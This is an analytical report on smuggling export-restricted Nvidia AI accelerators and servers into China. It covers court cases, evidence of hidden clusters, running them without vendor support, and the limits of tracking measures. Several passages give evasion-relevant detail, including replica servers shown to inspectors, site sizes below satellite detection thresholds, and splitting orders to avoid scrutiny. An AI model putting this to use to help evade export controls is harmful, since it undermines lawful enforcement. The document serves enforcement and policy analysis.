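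The biggest prosecution concerns complete servers. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged a co-founder of Supermicro, a manager in its Taiwan office and a contractor. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the court documents, from about 2024 the three allegedly arranged sales worth $2.5 billion to a company in Southeast Asia that passed servers on to buyers in China. The servers contained H100s, H200s and B200s.

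The Southeast Asian company's purchases totaled $2.5 billion. Prosecutors specifically allege that about $510 million worth of servers, sold between late April and mid-May 2025, went to China. They also allege more generally that most of the company's orders ended up there. At Epoch AI's ratio of 80,000 accelerators to $2.5 billion, $510 million would buy about 16,000 accelerators, eight times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. But prosecutors describe several brokers and purchasers, so the machines may not have gone to one site.

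The defendants allegedly showed inspectors replica servers that did not work. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers*, reports that one audit covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. If each unit represented a server with eight accelerators, the audit appeared to account for nearly 17,000 accelerators. Prosecutors allege that the defendants also showed replicas to a Commerce Department inspector in December 2025. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro itself, which says the defendants deceived it.

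Servers appear in the other large cases too:

- **Taiwan.** In August 2026 prosecutors charged several people with smuggling 74 servers to China. GZERO Media gives their value as roughly $40 million, or about $540,000 each.
- **Earthmade.** The owner of this Californian computer company was arrested on charges that he and others smuggled more than $300 million worth of accelerators to China in high-end servers in 2023 and 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. Prosecutors allege that the Chinese government was among the buyers.
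- **The Chinese market in 2025.** The *Financial Times* reported that July that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia accelerators had entered China after the United States restricted the H20. Newsio's *Nvidia addresses AI chip smuggling, says bootleg datacenters are a 'losing proposition'* says that the newspaper relied on sales contracts, company filings and people familiar with the deals. Epoch AI puts the quantity at about 24,000 accelerators, more than half of them B200s. The report mentioned servers from several established manufacturers, and some may be the same machines as in the Supermicro case.

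A buyer who gets whole servers doesn't have to find matching baseboards. An inspector who learns that accelerators are missing should therefore usually assume that the baseboards, CPUs and power supplies are missing too.

### Eight-accelerator servers and NVL72 racks

Smugglers and their clients prefer servers with eight accelerators to the much larger GB200 NVL72 because the smaller machines are easier to move covertly, according to people who described smuggling operations to The Information, a technology news site. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports* repeats this account. The sources are anonymous, but the known cases mostly fit what they said.

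Prices suggest that the smuggled accelerators came in individual servers rather than 72-accelerator racks. In the *New York Times* investigation *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang*, Zhao, Wee and colleagues found that a Chinese company had bought 28 Blackwell servers for nearly $15 million, or about $535,000 each. (Huang founded Megaspeed.) This almost matches the price per server in the Taiwanese case. A 72-accelerator rack should cost several times as much, since Morgan Stanley puts the newer Vera Rubin rack at $7.8 million. Supermicro's alleged sales also fit this pattern, because the H100 and H200 were never sold in NVL72 racks.

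*Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, says that a company at a Shanghai data centre offered a GB300 NVL72 rack as collateral for a loan. Bloomberg entered the serial number from the loan documents in the manufacturer's public warranty database and found a model name that matched the rack. A second company at the site described a GB200 server in its own loan documents, but it is unclear whether that means one compute tray or a whole rack.

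The first loan was for 96 million yuan, about $14 million. That is more than one rack of this kind should cost, so the collateral probably included other machines. How the rack reached China is unknown, but its presence there is strong evidence against the argument that such systems are too bulky to smuggle.

The claim about eight-accelerator servers fits the known cases well, but the reason for the pattern is less certain. Most of the documented shipments took place in 2025 or earlier, when NVL72 racks were new and lawful customers were competing for them. Smugglers may have moved fewer racks because fewer were for sale. If racks become more common on the black market, buyers will need fewer separate parts.

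### What observers have found in China

The evidence of clusters comes from five sets of reports, which differ in how directly anyone observed the machines.

| Case | Evidence | Working installation? | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Telecom | Readings from monitoring software | Observed | 32 accelerators observed |
| Companies that pledged servers for loans | Serial numbers and descriptions in filings | Inferred | Over 400 servers on record, across several companies |
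| Western China | Reports of construction | Not observed | 115,000 accelerators planned |
| Megaspeed | A gap between two counts | Not observed | About 50,000 accelerators unaccounted for |
| DeepSeek | Unnamed sources | Alleged | "Several thousand" accelerators alleged |

None of the reports describes a network between the servers, so its existence and speed are matters of inference in every case.

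**China Telecom.** This is the most direct but smallest observation. Lava, an Israeli security firm, identified 32 B300s, a more recent Blackwell accelerator, in the state-owned telephone company's network. It used readings from an Nvidia program that monitors the health of accelerators, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. The accelerators must have been installed and running to produce those readings.

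Thirty-two B300s would fill four eight-accelerator servers, which a single switch could connect. Lava could not tell where they were. They might belong to a customer of China Telecom, which carries other organisations' traffic. Lava could only find machines whose monitoring data was visible from outside, so there may be more.

The largest body of physical evidence comes from companies that pledged servers for loans. Zhao and colleagues read hundreds of pages of filings with China's central bank, in which companies list the equipment they have pledged to lenders. The filings do not mention Nvidia, but they include serial numbers, which the team looked up on the manufacturers' websites. The reporters found nearly 400 servers at three companies in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui. Most had H100s or H200s, and 28 had Blackwell accelerators.

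These servers belong to three companies in different parts of the country, so they aren't a single cluster. At eight accelerators each, they would hold about 3,200 in total, more than the 2,048 H800s on which DeepSeek trained V3. At the Shanghai site that had the GB300 rack, Bloomberg also found a record of 32 H200 servers, or 256 accelerators. However those are networked, they are enough to train a small model but far too few for a frontier one.

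Local media have said the Shanghai site is designed for up to 800,000 servers. Bloomberg notes that the hardware in the filings is a tiny fraction of that, and that it is unclear how far construction has progressed. The filings cover only machines that companies borrowed against, so they give a minimum count of the machines there. They do not prove that the machines run, although a lender would be unlikely to accept broken servers as collateral.

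Some of this equipment may also have arrived lawfully. The United States has allowed licensed sales of the H200 to China since early 2026. Zhao and colleagues note that warranties on most of the Gigabyte-made H100 and H200 servers began between March 2024 and August 2025, before any such licences, but they could not establish when the servers entered China. Licensed sales cannot explain the Blackwell accelerators, because the United States does not authorise their export to China.

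These companies were not hiding from their own government. They registered the servers with China's central bank, and one of the lenders belonged to a Shanghai government agency. The record is therefore better evidence about buyers who need to deceive only foreign authorities than about a group hiding from its own state or a state hiding from inspectors on its territory.

Bloomberg reported that operators in western China were building dozens of data centres that could house 115,000 restricted Nvidia accelerators. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* adds that, according to Bloomberg's sources, American officials now believe China has smuggled at least that many. The 115,000 figure is the data centres' planned capacity, and nobody has reported seeing that many accelerators installed.

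If "dozens" means at least 24 sites, the average would be at most about 4,800 accelerators per site. A site of that size with H100s would draw around 8 megawatts, little enough to look like an ordinary industrial site from above. One site might be much larger than the others, though. The report doesn't establish whether the operators obtained the accelerators they planned for.

The evidence on Megaspeed is a gap between the number of accelerators it imported and the number Nvidia found at its sites. According to reporting that Epoch AI quotes, the company imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing at least 136,000 accelerators, from 2023 to November 2025. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at the company's sites, it found servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 accelerators. Epoch AI believes the roughly 50,000 that Nvidia did not find are mostly Blackwells.

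The missing machines could have gone to China, or they could have been in storage, in transit or at sites that Nvidia didn't visit. Epoch AI's model therefore allows for the possibility that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 were diverted. No one has reported seeing them together, so they are not evidence of a 50,000-accelerator cluster.

The Department of Justice (2026) published a joint statement with the Commerce Department on the investigation in November. According to the Legal 500's account, Commerce began looking into Megaspeed in 2024. In June 2025 its agents and Singaporean police inspected the company, and Nvidia put it on a "no sell" list. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Bloomberg says it has no evidence that the company itself diverted hardware to the Shanghai site.

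Commerce put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List later that month. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the rule, in which Commerce bases the listings on a "significant risk" of diversion and does not assert that any took place.

Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports that Commerce left out a designation that would have extended Megaspeed's listing to many foreign-made goods. A separate worldwide rule covers advanced accelerators, so the omission probably matters more for the other parts of a cluster, since many switches and transceivers are made outside the United States.

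**DeepSeek.** The Information's report on DeepSeek would matter most for this question, but it is also the hardest to check. Six unnamed sources told the publication that DeepSeek had obtained several thousand Blackwell accelerators and was using them to develop its next model. They said that shell companies set up complete data centres in Southeast Asia, contractors for Nvidia's partners inspected them, and smugglers then took them apart and shipped the servers to China.

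If this is accurate, the buyer may also have received networking equipment. A data centre good enough to pass an inspection would probably have contained switches, network cards and cables, which could have been shipped with the servers. However, the report mentions only servers and does not describe the cluster that DeepSeek supposedly built from them.

The servers allegedly crossed the border in suitcases, but an eight-accelerator server weighs well over 100 kilograms, so a suitcase could hold only parts of one.

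Nvidia said it had seen no substantiation of "phantom datacenters", had received no tips about them and found the idea far-fetched. The Supermicro indictment, which came a few months later, alleges an equally elaborate effort to deceive inspectors, and that makes the DeepSeek story somewhat more plausible. However, the Supermicro defendants allegedly showed inspectors replicas of servers that had already left, whereas DeepSeek's suppliers are said to have installed real ones.

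Tom's Hardware also points to DeepSeek's stated plan to use more computing power for pretraining. This is weak evidence, since nearly every developer has the same plan and could pursue it with lawful or domestic accelerators. The two clusters DeepSeek has described, with A100 cards and H800 modules, used hardware that Nvidia could legally sell to China at the time.

The known orders suggest that a single buyer can get enough accelerators for a cluster of a few thousand. Sellers told the *New York Times* in 2024 that companies typically ordered 200 to 300 at a time, which would fill 25 to 38 servers, and one seller described an order for 2,000. Epoch AI's list includes a Chinese electrical appliance maker's $120 million order for 2,400. Above that scale, the public evidence consists of plans, discrepancies and totals across many buyers.

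### Is a smuggled data centre a losing proposition?

Nvidia disputes both the scale of smuggling and the usefulness of smuggled products. Responding to the *Financial Times* report in July 2025, a spokesperson said that trying to "cobble together" data centres from smuggled products was "a losing proposition, both technically and economically", because data centres need service and support, which Nvidia provides only for authorised products.

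The technical half of this argument applies better to loose parts than to whole servers, which are mostly what smugglers carry. The manufacturer has already mounted, wired and tested the accelerators in a server, so the buyer has little to assemble. The 32 accelerators in China Telecom's network were evidently working. Nvidia's refusal to repair smuggled servers is a more serious obstacle, and it grows with time because servers that work on arrival can fail later.

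Whether smuggled accelerators are worth buying depends on what else the buyer could get. Epoch AI says they can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. By its figures, computing hardware makes up about two-thirds of a site's cost, so paying that premium on all the hardware would raise the cost of the whole project by 34% to 68%. A company that can buy Blackwells legally would lose money at those prices. A company that can't might still pay them, particularly if it wants the computing power soon.

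Chinese lenders seem to have expected the servers to keep some value without Nvidia's support. Bloomberg found three loans, of 96, 90 and 200 million yuan (about $55 million in total), to companies that reported restricted Nvidia hardware as security or as part of the financed equipment. This is reasonable evidence that small installations are profitable, but not that a cluster of tens of thousands of accelerators would be, because failures are more frequent at that scale.

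Nvidia's argument that the smuggling cases are small depends on what they are compared with. A spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that recent court cases involved less than half of one percent of controlled products, "a drop in the bucket" compared with China's domestic computing power. The percentage is plausible under some definitions. If Epoch AI's 660,000 H100-equivalents are 3% of the world's stock, that stock is about 22 million. The $510 million of servers in the Supermicro case would then be a little over 0.1% of that stock, and all $2.5 billion about 0.6%.

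The comparison with China's own supply is much less favourable to Nvidia. According to Epoch AI, the computing power in the publicly alleged smuggling cases alone equals about a quarter of what China has imported legally or made itself, or about a seventh if Megaspeed is excluded. This share, and how the hardware is distributed among buyers, are what matter to a policy that aims to limit Chinese AI.

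American officials have also argued that Nvidia should have noticed the missing infrastructure. According to Engadget, they believe the Southeast Asian company in the Supermicro case, a start-up in Thailand, lacked the 100 megawatts of data-centre space that its purchases would have needed. All of Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres in operation. Nvidia replied that a start-up planning to grow in a friendly country is not a warning sign, and that a young company can borrow against its servers to pay for a building. That is true of some customers, so a lack of capacity at the time of purchase cannot prove diversion.

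Nvidia has since become more cautious. GZERO Media reports that it told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would hire a chief compliance officer and require overseas buyers to run software that tracks where its products are. The next day its chief executive told members of Congress that the company had followed the export rules and had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed would divert them.

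## Can a cluster be kept running without the manufacturer's help?

Nvidia refuses to service smuggled accelerators, and in a cluster of 16,384 accelerators something interrupts training every few hours. A covert buyer therefore needs other sources of parts, software and skilled help, and it loses computing time while broken machines wait for repair.

### What the maker supplies after the sale

Nvidia usually replaces a lawful buyer's accelerator if it fails under warranty, which normally lasts three years, according to industry sources in *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (Reuters, via BNN Bloomberg, 2025). The buyer also gets software updates and, for a large installation, engineers who help bring it into service.

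Much of the software is available to anyone.

| Item | Can a buyer get it without the maker? |
|---|---|
| Drivers, CUDA and Fabric Manager | Yes, as public downloads |
| Nvidia's communication library (NCCL) | Yes, it is open source, and Meta runs its own version |
| Server firmware | Often, because many server makers publish it |
| Accelerator and baseboard firmware | Partly. Some comes with the public driver, and the rest mostly through server makers and support accounts |
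| Ethernet switch software | Yes, if the switch can run the open-source system SONiC. Commercial systems usually require an account for updates |
| InfiniBand network management | Yes for the basic program, which is open source. Nvidia's fuller management software needs a licence |
| Replacement parts and engineers | Not from Nvidia, so only from traders, repair firms or the buyer's own staff |

Buyers depend on the maker most for firmware, the low-level software stored on a device. Nvidia signs its firmware cryptographically, and the hardware rejects any version without a valid signature, so a buyer can't fix a fault in it. But the signature only proves who wrote the file, so the same update works on a smuggled board unless Nvidia adds a check on the device's location or owner.

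Other makers' firmware can cause trouble too. Meta's paper *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* describes a firmware bug that switched some solid-state drives to read-only mode. An operator without the drive maker's fix could buy different drives, which is easier than replacing an accelerator.

Switch software is less of a constraint. Araujo and colleagues report that OpenAI and its partners ran their MRC protocol on Nvidia's Ethernet switches under both Nvidia's Cumulus operating system and the open-source SONiC. A buyer with Nvidia switches can therefore keep them up to date without an Nvidia account, though its engineers have to do more of the work.

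The value of commissioning help is harder to judge. *From Detection to Recovery* describes an example from a South Korean cluster of 504 B200s, which staff from five organisations, including Nvidia's Korean branch and the storage supplier, ran together. When they started a job on 60 servers, loading the data took more than eight hours, although tests on two to four servers had shown no problem. The teams compared their measurements and found that the 60 servers were sending the storage system a very large number of small requests. They reorganised the data files and changed the storage settings, and loading then took less than eight minutes.

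None of those changes involved Nvidia's products, so a good team might have managed without Nvidia's staff. A covert operator would still have to find such faults alone, and couldn't do so on a small test system.

### How often clusters break down

The best-known failure figures come from Meta's training of Llama 3 in 2024. Unexpected faults interrupted training 419 times in 54 days on up to 16,384 H100s, or about once every three hours. The table converts this and newer figures to a common rate, assuming eight accelerators per server.

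| Cluster | Interruptions | Per 1,000 servers a day |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 16,384 accelerators | One every 3.1 hours | 3.8 |
| Later Meta job, about 32,000 accelerators | One every 2.6 hours | 2.3 |
| Meta, 100,000 accelerators | One every 18 minutes | 6.4 |
| South Korean cluster, 504 accelerators | 17 in 55 days | 4.9 |

Meta's rate per server fell after Llama 3, partly because its engineers began removing malfunctioning accelerators sooner. The rate per server for 100,000 accelerators is nearly three times that of the 32,000-accelerator job, so failures may increase faster than the number of servers. The Korean figure covers few servers and includes cases where a machine only slowed down.

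Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions in the 32,000-accelerator job. The accelerators' memory was the largest single cause, at 23%, followed by devices on the PCIe connections (18%), which included drives and accelerators. Switches and cables caused 5%. An H100 has memory errors 3.2 times as often as an A100, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), so memory may be a growing problem.

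In the Korean cluster, five of the 17 faults were NVLink errors, the most common type. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a different training run, attributes most NVLink faults to failures of the NVSwitch chips, which only Nvidia makes.

A few bad servers cause much of the trouble. Three of the Korean cluster's 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators left a server out of a job. At Meta, seven servers caused 37 interruptions through numerical errors, though engineers needed several hours to several days to trace each cause. An operator without support can therefore prevent many failures by retiring its worst servers.

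Network link failures are milder. Most are flaps, in which a link drops and comes back without a new part. Nvidia's engineers assumed 10 flaps a minute when simulating a network of about 64,000 accelerators, a rate that *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* describes as very high and seen only in a small fraction of a cluster's running time. Araujo and colleagues largely ignore flapping links between switches and give their repair a low priority, because MRC routes traffic around them. They also reboot faulty switches in the upper layer while training continues, and did so four times during one job on 75,000 accelerators.

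### How many spares a cluster uses

At 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, a cluster of 16,384 accelerators in 2,048 servers would have roughly 4.7 a day, or 1,700 a year. Faults in the accelerators themselves, mostly in their memory and arithmetic units, caused 32% of Meta's interruptions. The same share of 1,700 would be about 540 a year.

Many of these faults disappear after a reset, and some occur repeatedly in the same accelerator. If between a quarter and all of the faults lead to a replacement, the cluster needs 140 to 540 replacement accelerators a year, or 0.8–3.3% of its total. The Korean operators report one replacement among 504 accelerators in 55 days, equivalent to 1.3% a year, but one replacement is weak evidence.

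The need could be greater. GPUs in the supercomputer Titan, which ran from 2012 to 2019, lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing, according to *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation. The model therefore uses a failure rate of 0.3 a year, at which the cluster would lose about 4,900 accelerators annually. Titan's replacement GPUs lasted longer than the originals, so that figure is better treated as an upper limit. Failure rates also change over time, and varied by a factor of seven in one cluster of 16,000 A100s, according to *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism*.

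*The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that 0.057% of the links between network cards and their first switches failed each month at Alibaba. If all 49,152 links in a full-bandwidth network for 16,384 H100s fail at that rate, and each failure uses up one transceiver, the cluster needs about 340 replacement transceivers a year.

Huawei's engineers give a higher figure. In *UB-Mesh* (2025) they estimate 574 optical link failures a year in a conventional switched network for about 8,000 accelerators. Doubling that gives about 1,150 for 16,384 accelerators, although the network in Huawei's estimate may have more optical links per accelerator. The paper argues for a design with far fewer optical parts, so they had a reason to choose a pessimistic figure for the conventional one.

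The likely range is therefore 340 to 1,150 transceivers a year, or at most about 1% of the network's 98,304. At roughly $330 each, even 1,150 would cost less than $400,000.

The cluster would also need some spare network cards and a few spare switches. *SHIFT* (2025) reports that Alibaba attributed 9.1% of its training failures to network cards. At that share, they would cause about 160 of the 1,700 interruptions. At Alibaba's rate of serious switch faults, 0.051% a month, 1,280 switches would have about eight a year, and a reboot would fix some of those.

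### China's repair trade

Nvidia cannot legally repair restricted accelerators in China or supply replacements for them. Chinese law doesn't forbid owning or repairing them, so a local repair industry has developed. In July 2025 around a dozen firms specialised in these repairs, according to the owners of two of them in Shenzhen, who spoke to Reuters anonymously.

| | First firm | Second firm |
|---|---|---|
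| Earlier business | Repairing gaming GPUs for 15 years | Renting out GPUs |
| Began repairing AI accelerators | Late 2024 | 2025 |
| Capacity | Up to 500 a month | Up to 200 a month |
| Price per repair | 10,000–20,000 yuan ($1,400–2,800) | About 10% of the accelerator's original price |

The first firm has a test room that can hold 256 servers, where it imitates customers' data centres to check its repairs. With eight accelerators in each server, a full room would have 2,048 accelerators, as many as the cluster on which DeepSeek trained V3. The repair work generally includes finding and fixing faults in circuit boards and memory, and replacing broken parts.

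A cluster of 16,384 accelerators that needs 140 to 540 repairs a year would send out 12 to 45 accelerators a month, a small part of the first firm's capacity. But industry sources told the reporters that an Nvidia GPU generally runs for two to five years before it needs repair, and that some in China had been running around the clock for years. At that rate the cluster would need 3,300 to 8,200 repairs a year, and the upper figure exceeds the first firm's capacity.

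The failure rate also affects whether repair firms could keep up nationally. If all dozen firms had the average capacity of these two, they could repair about 50,000 accelerators a year. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled, which is roughly 370,000 actual accelerators if the mix matches its list of cases. The firms would then be able to repair about 14% of the smuggled stock each year, which is plenty at Meta's failure rates but too little if every accelerator needs repair within two to five years. Most of the stock is still young, so demand for repairs will probably rise.

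Both firms mainly fix H100s. Their skills should carry over to the similar H200, but less easily to newer systems. Neither firm can provide new accelerators or write firmware. The operator of a hidden cluster would also have to let an outside repair firm see its hardware, or else hire or train its own technicians, which a state could do more easily than a small group.

### Are rack-scale systems harder to maintain?

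A technician can replace a single accelerator module in an eight-accelerator H100 server, but the smallest practical replacement in a GB200 NVL72 is a board with two accelerators and a CPU, which costs more. The NVL72's switch trays are easier to swap than the switch chips on an H100 server's baseboard, but a buyer without Nvidia's support has to find a spare tray, and few companies other than lawful rack owners have any use for one.

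In a larger scale-up group, each failure interrupts more of the training run, and failures may also be more frequent. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* predicts higher failure rates than in eight-accelerator servers, because a rack has more memory and more cables. It assumes that hardware repairs take three to five days, and says this might be optimistic for parts in high demand.

A buyer who can't get the manufacturer's help will probably wait longer for repairs. Suppose that Meta's interruption rate for 32,000 accelerators applies, that 78% of interruptions are hardware faults, and that each fault puts a machine out of service until someone repairs it.

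| | Repairs take 4 days | Repairs take 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-accelerator servers with a fault at any time | 0.7% | 5% |
| 72-accelerator racks with a fault at any time | 6% | 38% |

These shares are too high in one respect, because a reboot clears many hardware faults. But they show how much more a rack owner loses from slow repairs. A rack with a fault can still be used, since developers can split a model over its working accelerators, as *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* proposes. Spare trays on site would also cut the repair delay to hours, but the buyer would have to acquire them along with the racks.

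Slow servicing affects lawful operators as well. *SIGMA* (2025) describes jobs run on about 2,000 newly introduced accelerators, where the time it took to repair a server depended mainly on the schedule of the outside company that did the servicing. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM had hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month in its AI clusters, and that many of the failures needed the vendor's help.

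Future networks may also be harder to repair. Technicians can pull out a faulty transceiver and plug in another, but co-packaged optics put the optical parts next to the switch chip. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives* (2026) treats those parts as impossible to replace once installed. In *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2026) expect large cloud companies to adopt such switches slowly, partly because they are hard to service. A covert buyer can avoid the problem for now by choosing switches with ordinary transceivers.

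### Does missing support make a cluster uneconomic?

Nvidia again argued in the same Reuters report that its products need its support, and called using restricted ones without it "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". The technical claim is too strong, because repair firms would have few customers if unsupported accelerators soon became useless. Reuters' *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3 billion in Chinese AI projects*, a review of more than 150 Chinese documents, found customers operating restricted Nvidia processors in late 2026, though some of the projects were only plans. None of this shows that an unsupported cluster of 16,384 accelerators would run well.

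The economic claim can be tested with rough numbers. At the average of about $31,000 per accelerator in the Supermicro case, servers included, the cluster would cost about $510 million. It has two main extra costs:

- **Spare servers.** If repairs take a month instead of four days, about 110 servers are out of service at any time instead of 15. Buying the difference in advance adds about 5% to the price.
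- **Repairs and replacements.** Replacing 0.8–3.3% of the accelerators each year costs about that share of the purchase price. The repair trade's pessimistic lifetimes imply $5 million to $23 million a year at the first firm's prices, or 1–4.5%.

Over three years this adds up to roughly 8–18% of the price of the servers, or more for a buyer who depends on NVL72 racks and has to stock whole trays. Lawful buyers pay for support too, so the extra cost is somewhat smaller. Either way, it is less than the 50–100% premium on smuggled accelerators.

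Downtime could cost more than parts. Meta's 32,000-accelerator job spent 95–97% of its time on useful training, which works out to five to eight minutes lost per interruption. In the Korean cluster, the median downtime was 1.9 hours when software restarted the job automatically and 3.3 hours when staff restarted it by hand. The table applies these times to clusters of two sizes, assuming Meta's rate of interruptions.

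| Time lost per interruption | 2,048 accelerators (one interruption in 41 hours) | 16,384 accelerators (one in 5.1 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 minutes, as at Meta | Under 1% | 2% |
| 1.9 hours | 4% | 27% |
| 3.3 hours | 7% | 39% |

Nvidia's staff were helping to run the Korean cluster, so a lack of support can't explain its slow restarts. Meta recovers faster because its engineers wrote software that finds the faulty server within seconds and it keeps spare accelerators ready to take over. But even Meta found that at 100,000 accelerators, ordinary restarts would leave only 44% of the time for training. It raised that share to 80% by redesigning its method so that most of the cluster keeps working while one part recovers.

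An operator with weak software could therefore lose a quarter or more of a 16,384-accelerator cluster's time, with or without Nvidia's help. No public data compare supported and unsupported clusters, so any estimate of how much of that loss comes from missing support is a guess. A team as capable as DeepSeek's might lose a few percent of its cluster's time to missing support. A less experienced team would do better with several clusters of about 2,000 accelerators, where the same slow restarts take up 4–7% of the time.

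China is the easiest place to run unsupported hardware, mainly because of its repair firms. A state without them would have to send accelerators abroad for repair or buy several years of spares at the start. Returning accelerators to Nvidia would be risky, because a warranty claim normally requires the serial number, and Nvidia would then learn where a missing accelerator had gone.

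## Would tracking or restricting these parts expose or slow a hidden cluster?

A serial number can reveal a diverted accelerator only if someone has recorded where that accelerator should be, and usually nobody has. According to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*, a working paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, neither exporters nor the US Commerce Department can reliably tell who holds AI chips after export. Most proposals for closing this gap cover only accelerators, but some could extend to the servers that contain them or the network that connects them.

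### Registering servers and boards

A register would list each accelerator's serial number, owner and location, and owners would report every sale or move. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight plans for enforcing international AI agreements, seven of which include such a register. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also recommends that states report suspicious shipments to allies and verify that owners really dispose of obsolete chips.

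Adding servers and racks to the register would be cheap, because manufacturers already give them serial numbers. Smuggled hardware also usually travels in this form. The journalists who traced restricted servers in China by serial number could not establish when the machines had arrived. A register would have given them each server's last reported owner, the starting point for an investigation.

Inspections would be quicker too, because an inspector could check one number per server instead of eight. If 10% of the 2,048 servers that should be at a site were gone, an inspector who checked 30 at random would have a 96% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.9³⁰). But the inspector may not have a list to check against. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that American export filings record cumulative shipments, not what is at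 a site today, and that the general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. They also advise inspectors to test whether machines work, since the Supermicro defendants allegedly showed inspectors replicas.

Registering baseboards separately would add little at first. It would help trace someone assembling loose modules, but such cases are a tiny share of those known. It might matter more later if a register of servers pushed smugglers towards loose parts.

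A register contains only what owners report, so a diverted server stays listed at its last declared address until somebody checks. Location verification could help detect the move. A trusted computer at a known place sends the accelerator a message, and the accelerator signs a reply with a secret key. The time this takes gives a maximum distance between the two, since a signal needs about a millisecond to travel 100 kilometres through fibre and back.

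This measurement is imprecise because the reply passes through the server's operating system and network card and then the internet, all of which add a variable delay. The verifier has to allow for that delay, and an owner can use the allowance to hide extra distance. In *5G CATS*, Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) propose putting a mobile-phone radio inside the accelerator's own package, so that the reply bypasses the server. They have not built the hardware, but in their simulations the system detected every attempt to relay the signal over 300 kilometres, compared with 2,000 kilometres for ordinary 5G.

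Avellar and Grunewald note that location checks also reveal little while accelerators are in transit or in a warehouse. An accelerator in a crate would not respond to a check, and neither would one in a hidden cluster with no outside connection, so regulators would need a rule about how long an owner may leave an accelerator unreachable.

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in 2025. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, the bill would require security features, possibly including location checks, on accelerators and the machines that contain them. It would not cover switches or empty baseboards.

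### Bulk orders as a warning sign

A full-bandwidth network for 16,384 H100s needs 1,280 switches with 64 ports each. Whether such an order would expose a hidden cluster depends on how many legitimate buyers place similar ones. Nobody seems to publish that number, but two rough estimates of it are similar.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts. An ordinary 10-megawatt site with 12-kilowatt racks would have about 640 racks, if cooling and other losses add 30% to the servers' power use. With two switches per rack, it would need about 1,280 switches. If operators replace their switches every five years, 67 to 265 of these data centres would need an order of this size each year.

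The other estimate is based on spending. By Bernstein's cost figures, 1,280 switches would cost roughly $30–60 million. Companies spend more than $40 billion a year on Ethernet switches. If a tenth of that spending goes to orders of this size, there are about 70 to 130 such orders a year.

A covert buyer who placed one large order would be among perhaps 100 to 200 lawful buyers. Investigators could work through a list of that length, mainly by looking for buyers with no accelerators on record and no other obvious need for the switches. Counting only the fastest switches would shorten the list, because most ordinary racks use ports slower than 400 gigabits per second.

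The signal weakens quickly for smaller clusters. A cluster of 2,048 H100s needs 96 switches, about as many as an ordinary site of 0.75 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten can only narrow the number of data centres above one megawatt to between 1,325 and 30,000. On the same five-year cycle, these would place 265 to 6,000 innocent orders a year. A state that split its accelerators among 25 small sites would be very hard to find this way, unless investigators could tell that one buyer was behind all 25 orders.

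Larger switches cause a similar problem. With the newest switch models and two network planes, 16,384 accelerators need only 384 switches, which is as many as an ordinary site of about 3 megawatts uses. A warning threshold of 1,280 switches would miss this buyer, and lowering it to 384 would flag many more innocent ones. Buying the newest models might still be a clue while few ordinary operators use them.

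Transceivers are a worse signal than switches because the full-bandwidth network needs at most 98,304 of them, or about 16 hours of the world's output of fast modules, most of which is Chinese. InfiniBand switches are the best signal because they have one main seller, Nvidia, and few large buyers. A rule that required Nvidia to report unexplained orders would probably produce few false alarms, but it would push covert buyers towards Ethernet.

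### How small a site can stay hidden

Investigators who have a suspect still need to find the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, which they equate with 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. This is mainly because cooling towers and large water-cooled chillers are economic only above 5 to 10 megawatts. A 10-megawatt cluster fits in about 2,000 square metres, and a building that small with a row of cooling towers stands out, because only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

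A 1-megawatt site can use the kind of air-cooled chillers that hospitals and supermarkets have. A 100-kilowatt site fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

The 10-megawatt figure is uncertain because it comes from a single open study. In that study, an image classifier found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones. There were only four smaller ones, all of 3.2 megawatts or less, so the study did not test whether the classifier could find a site of 6 or 8 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better.

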